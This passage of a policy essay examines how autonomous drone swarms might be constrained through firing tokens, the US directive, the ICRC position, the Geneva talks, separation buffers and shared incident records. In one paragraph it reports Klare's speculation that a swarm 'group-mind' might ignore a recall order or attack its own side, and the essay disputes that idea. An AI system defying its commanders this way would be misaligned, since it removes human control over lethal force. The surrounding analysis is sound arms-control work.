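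If message losses were independent, the chance of missing eight in a row (four seconds' worth) from the same neighbour would be about one in 1,500, but jamming could block all eight. An older box may also be wrong if the sender has since received a new order.

An enemy drone would not send a box, so the defender would have to assume that it could fly anywhere its speed allowed. After four seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second could be anywhere within 120 metres. For Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at 600 km/h, the distance is about 670 metres. A swarm that braked whenever an enemy might come too close would be stopped for much of a battle, and braking would not prevent an enemy from ramming it.

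A limit on firing can be enforced without information about the enemy. Suppose 100 drones, each with one munition, must not fire more than five times in total without further permission from a person. Before launch, an operator gives one electronic token to each of five drones. A drone can fire only if it has a token, and firing deletes the token. A drone may send its token to another by radio, but it must delete its own copy first, so if the message is lost, the token is lost too. Each message must name one recipient, which accepts it only once. Otherwise an enemy could record the message and replay it to create extra tokens.

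The total of shots fired and tokens still on drones or in transit starts at five and never rises. The swarm therefore cannot fire more than five times, regardless of its size or what the enemy does. The proof requires only that the target-selection software cannot alter the tokens.

Tokens would greatly limit the runaway exchange described earlier, in which the two sides used up 100 drones each. There could be at most 105 attacks if only Blue used tokens, and at most ten if both sides did. But five decoys would be enough to use up all Blue's tokens, so a limit low enough to contain an accident might also make Blue lose a battle.

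The proof also does not cover whether the five shots hit the right targets. A developer can prove that a drone never fires unless its sensor has registered an attack, but not that an attack has taken place. The proof holds only if the weapon carries out its program correctly, since a short circuit could fire a munition without a token.

Red also cannot check a limit that exists only in Blue's software. Red would have better evidence if Blue sent up only five armed drones, provided Red could tell which were armed.

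## What military rules and treaty talks require

Proof and testing cannot remove all the unpredictability from autonomous weapons, so a government that fields them has to decide how much to accept. American rules require developers to test weapons against opponents who adapt, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable. Both focus on how one side's weapons behave. A few other proposals cover encounters between opposing weapons and are partly based on Cold War agreements between navies.

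### How much unpredictability is acceptable

Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that predictability depends on whether one looks at the individual drones or the whole swarm. Each drone's movements may become harder to predict while the swarm becomes more reliable at its task. This unpredictability can help by making the swarm harder to defend against. Trusilo concludes that ethical rules cannot simply demand predictability and must account for the level at which people judge a system and how much risk they will tolerate.

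In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, Byrnes and Olson propose building an "emergent function weapon", a group of simple devices that is useful only as a group. No single device's program contains the overall task. They compare it to ants, which wander about when there are four of them but organise themselves once there are enough, perhaps 40 or 400. Designers would need extensive simulation to find settings that produce the right group behaviour. One advantage is that the sensitive information is spread across the group, so an enemy who captured one device would presumably learn less from it.

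A swarm can reliably achieve its purpose and still do something terrible. Suppose each drone independently has a 50 per cent chance of hitting an enemy radar and a 1 per cent chance of hitting something it should not, and the mission needs at least five hits on radars. Increasing the swarm from ten drones to twenty raises the chance of success from 62 to 99 per cent, but it also raises the chance of at least one wrongful hit from 10 to 18 per cent. Trusilo could reply that a government should set a tolerable risk of wrongful hits for the whole swarm and test for that too. This is sensible, provided that the tests resemble battle conditions.

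Byrnes and Olson's design has another weakness. If a group organises itself only when it has at least 40 devices, an enemy who reduces it from 50 to 39 may change what the survivors do as well as how much they do. Designers could include such losses in their simulations, but they would have to guess how the enemy would inflict them.

In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Klare fears that swarms will choose tactics their commanders never imagined. A swarm might, for example, destroy communications that the enemy uses for both conventional and nuclear forces. Klare also speculates that a "group-mind" might ignore an order to return to base, or attack its own side.

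The claim about a group mind is the weaker part of this argument. The swarms in the studies described earlier show no sign of one, and a developer can keep some limits outside the software that chooses tactics, as with the firing tokens. The danger to nuclear communications is more serious because it does not depend on the swarm rebelling. A commander who specifies a goal and leaves the means open has already allowed an attack on them. Putting nuclear communications sites on a list of forbidden targets protects only the ones the commander knows about.

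Altmann and Sauer object that tests of one swarm cannot show how it will behave when an enemy's swarm reacts to it. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which favoured rapid military use of AI, shared this worry. In its 2021 report, quoted by Klare, it warned of "challenging and untested complexities of interaction between AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems".

The best reply to Altmann and Sauer is that some limits on a swarm hold whatever the opponent does. If a swarm has only five firing tokens, its commander can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about where each drone goes. Unpredictable movement is much harder to justify when the only evidence of safety comes from tests that relied on guesses about how opponents would behave.

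### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was the most recent as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version appears to be public. The 2023 text is therefore still the best guide to what the department requires, although it may no longer be in force.

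Under the 2023 text, tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Before fielding the weapon, the department must show that it can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

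The directive sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may fail. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

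Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If countermeasures changed as fast as they do in Ukraine, reviewers would have to work very quickly or approve weapons for a wide range of countermeasures from the start.

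The exemptions from senior review matter more for interaction, because they cover the weapons most likely to face an enemy's autonomous drones at machine speed. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, vehicles or ships with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. Similar weapons that defend drones are also exempt. The department still has to test these weapons, and an operator can intervene but may have only seconds to do so. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, even though a sudden move by one could cause a false alarm in an enemy swarm.

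A runaway exchange would also fit awkwardly into the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. If an American swarm misreads a glint of sunlight and fires at a Chinese swarm, the shot is an unintended engagement. But if the Chinese swarm fires first by mistake and the American swarm fires back as its commanders intended, the American shots are not unintended engagements, even if they help start a war that neither government wanted. Testers who counted only unintended engagements could therefore rate highly a swarm that escalates every mistake the other side makes.

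The directive lists jamming, decoys and other enemy actions among the causes of failure. A thorough tester could treat an enemy swarm as one of these, but the directive does not specifically require a test in which two autonomous systems keep reacting to each other.

American policy may also be moving towards less direct human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

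### British policy

Allies do not share one standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is more explicit about unpredictability than the American directive. As Trusilo notes, it lists the risk that some systems "may behave unpredictably, particularly in new or complex environments", and an encounter with an enemy swarm would presumably count as such an environment. It also treats complete transparency about how every system works as neither desirable nor practicable. The American directive is more useful to testers because it specifies what tests must cover and who must approve the weapon. Neither policy states how predictable a swarm must be when it meets another country's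 swarm.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC would go further than either government. In a May 2021 position paper, it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended effective human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them.

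The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The less that person can foresee, the harder it is to make these judgements.

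The ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects, so it does not necessarily rule out the swarms Trusilo has in mind. A swarm whose drones take unpredictable paths could pass if its commander knew which targets it would attack and how much damage it could do. But explaining the effects is a separate requirement, and a trained neural network could be quite predictable and still fail it.

Encounters with enemy weapons make the test harder to apply. If "sufficiently" means that a commander must foresee how an enemy's secret software will respond, almost no weapon that reacts to an enemy's could pass. If foreseeing the effects in tests against likely opponents is enough, the ban would miss Altmann and Sauer's scenario. A workable compromise would be to require a limit that holds whatever the enemy does, such as a maximum number of shots. The ban covers how armies use a weapon as well as how engineers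 design it, so the same swarm could be lawful over an empty sea but unlawful beside a rival swarm during a crisis.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's expert group agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits make a weapon's effects easier to foresee, but they do not set a required level of predictability. The group's 2025 draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Anews reports that the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

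The conference ended early on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

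The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a resolution in favour of negotiations.

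The talks are far from regulating interaction, as the 2025 draft's definition shows. The definition can treat linked drones as a single system, so a rule on predictability could apply to a whole swarm, but not to two opposing swarms together, because only "functionally integrated" weapons are covered. Each state would be responsible for its own swarm, and both could comply even if the two swarms were dangerous together. The limits on area and duration could still reduce the risks of interaction, though they are meant to keep each side's own weapons under control.

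### Limits on area, time and distance

A limit on area reduces the number of opposing weapons that can meet, and can stop a fight from spreading to swarms elsewhere. A limit on time reduces the chance of a false alarm during each mission. For example, if a swarm averages one false alarm per 1,000 hours near an opponent, cutting a patrol from ten hours to one reduces that chance from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the commander flies ten short patrols instead, the total risk is unchanged, but people get nine more opportunities to decide whether to continue.

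Neither limit slows an exchange once it has begun. The runaway exchange described earlier used up 200 drones in nine seconds, so a one-hour limit would have made no difference. Red can also verify only part of Blue's compliance. Radar shows where Blue's drones fly and how long they stay up, but not whether their software would make them turn back. A small battery is better evidence of compliance than a software timer, if Red has captured or inspected a drone of that type.

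Keeping opposing swarms apart would address the need for split-second reactions, which is central to Altmann and Sauer's argument. Suppose Blue wants a minute to check a warning before it responds. If Red's drones can fly at 30 metres per second, the swarms must stay at least 1.8 km apart. The distance rises to 10 km for jet-powered drones flying at 600 km/h, and to 60 km for a missile travelling at 1 km per second. The buffer therefore depends on the speed of Red's fastest weapon, which Blue can estimate more easily than it can guess how Red's software will behave.

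Separation is the easiest of these measures to verify, because both sides can watch the gap all the time. But small drones are hard to detect at long range, and jamming can make one stray across the line. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to treat a single intruder, for instance by following it and warning its owner before anyone fires. They would also have to agree where the line is, which may be impossible when the crisis is about who controls the area. A government might also send drones across the line on purpose to show resolve.

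### Signals and conduct

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their warships had to keep clear of each other to avoid collisions, could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and had to use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

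Rules for swarms might forbid a drone from flying straight at an opposing drone within a set distance, or from locking a targeting radar onto it, as the Patriot battery did to the F-16 in 2003. A drone that has to turn suddenly to avoid a collision could broadcast a standard message explaining the move. These measures would prevent the first step in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, in which one swarm mistakes an innocent movement for an attack.

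Agreements on conduct could also have the same perverse effect as better sensors in the crisis game. If drones that are not attacking stop making threatening moves, such a move becomes stronger evidence of an attack and a stronger reason to strike. An agreement would therefore work best alongside something that makes waiting less dangerous, such as distance or drones kept in reserve.

An enemy could also broadcast the harmless message while attacking. A swarm should therefore treat the message as a reason to check again, if it can safely do so, and never as proof of peaceful intent.

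Each side can verify such conduct by recording how the other's drones move and what they transmit. Neither side has to reveal its code, which is a big advantage over rules about software. However, the recordings do not show what the drones would do in situations that have not yet occurred, such as after a first shot.

The two sides might also agree to limit how many shots their swarms fire back for each one they receive. Neither could check the other's limit beforehand, but a limit on one side can be enough to end an exchange. Suppose Blue fires two shots for every one it receives, while Red fires an average of 0.4. Each Blue shot then leads to an average of 0.8 more Blue shots in the next round, so the exchange dies out. If Blue fires one shot by mistake, the two sides fire seven on average, including that one. Red does not have to trust Blue, but it must estimate how strongly Blue's software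 reacts. Red would also be at a disadvantage if Blue's attack were deliberate.

Both sides could also program their swarms to pause for five seconds after a first shot, like the trading halt in 2010. But each side would have a reason to cheat, because a swarm that kept firing would face an enemy that had stopped. Neither side could check the other's software in advance.

Such agreements are more realistic for crises than for war. In 1972, both navies wanted to avoid accidental collisions, whereas enemies at war want to surprise each other.

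### Records for a later inquiry

Recorded data cannot stop the first exchange of fire, but evidence that it began with a sensor error could give both governments a reason to hold back afterwards. The data would also show developers which interaction to look for in future tests.

The US Department of Defense requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. It also requires data to be collected after initial operational testing when its testing director orders it. These records are for American use, but an inquiry into an interaction between opposing weapons would need data from both sides, including what each weapon detected, when it fired and which rule caused it to fire.

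Both governments would worry about giving away secrets or receiving a forgery. Mark Gubrud and Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), as a way to check that people had controlled each attack. A weapon's owner keeps the full record secret but gives out a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. If investigators later request the record, they can recalculate the hash and detect any changes made after it was given out. The hash does not prove that the record was originally accurate. Investigators could test this by comparing the two sides' records, since a missile launch recorded by one swarm should also appear in the other's sensor data.

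One-way drones usually destroy their records when they explode. To save the data, they would have to transmit it first, which could reveal their position and would fail under jamming. A surviving drone or a ground radar could record part of the encounter.

The other difficulty is that investigations are slow. Investigators took nearly five months to explain the 2010 market crash, while leaders in a crisis might have to decide within hours whether to retaliate. Governments could agree in advance to exchange a minimal record immediately after an incident, perhaps only the time and place of each launch. This would reveal little about their algorithms and might show who fired first, but it would not explain why they fired.
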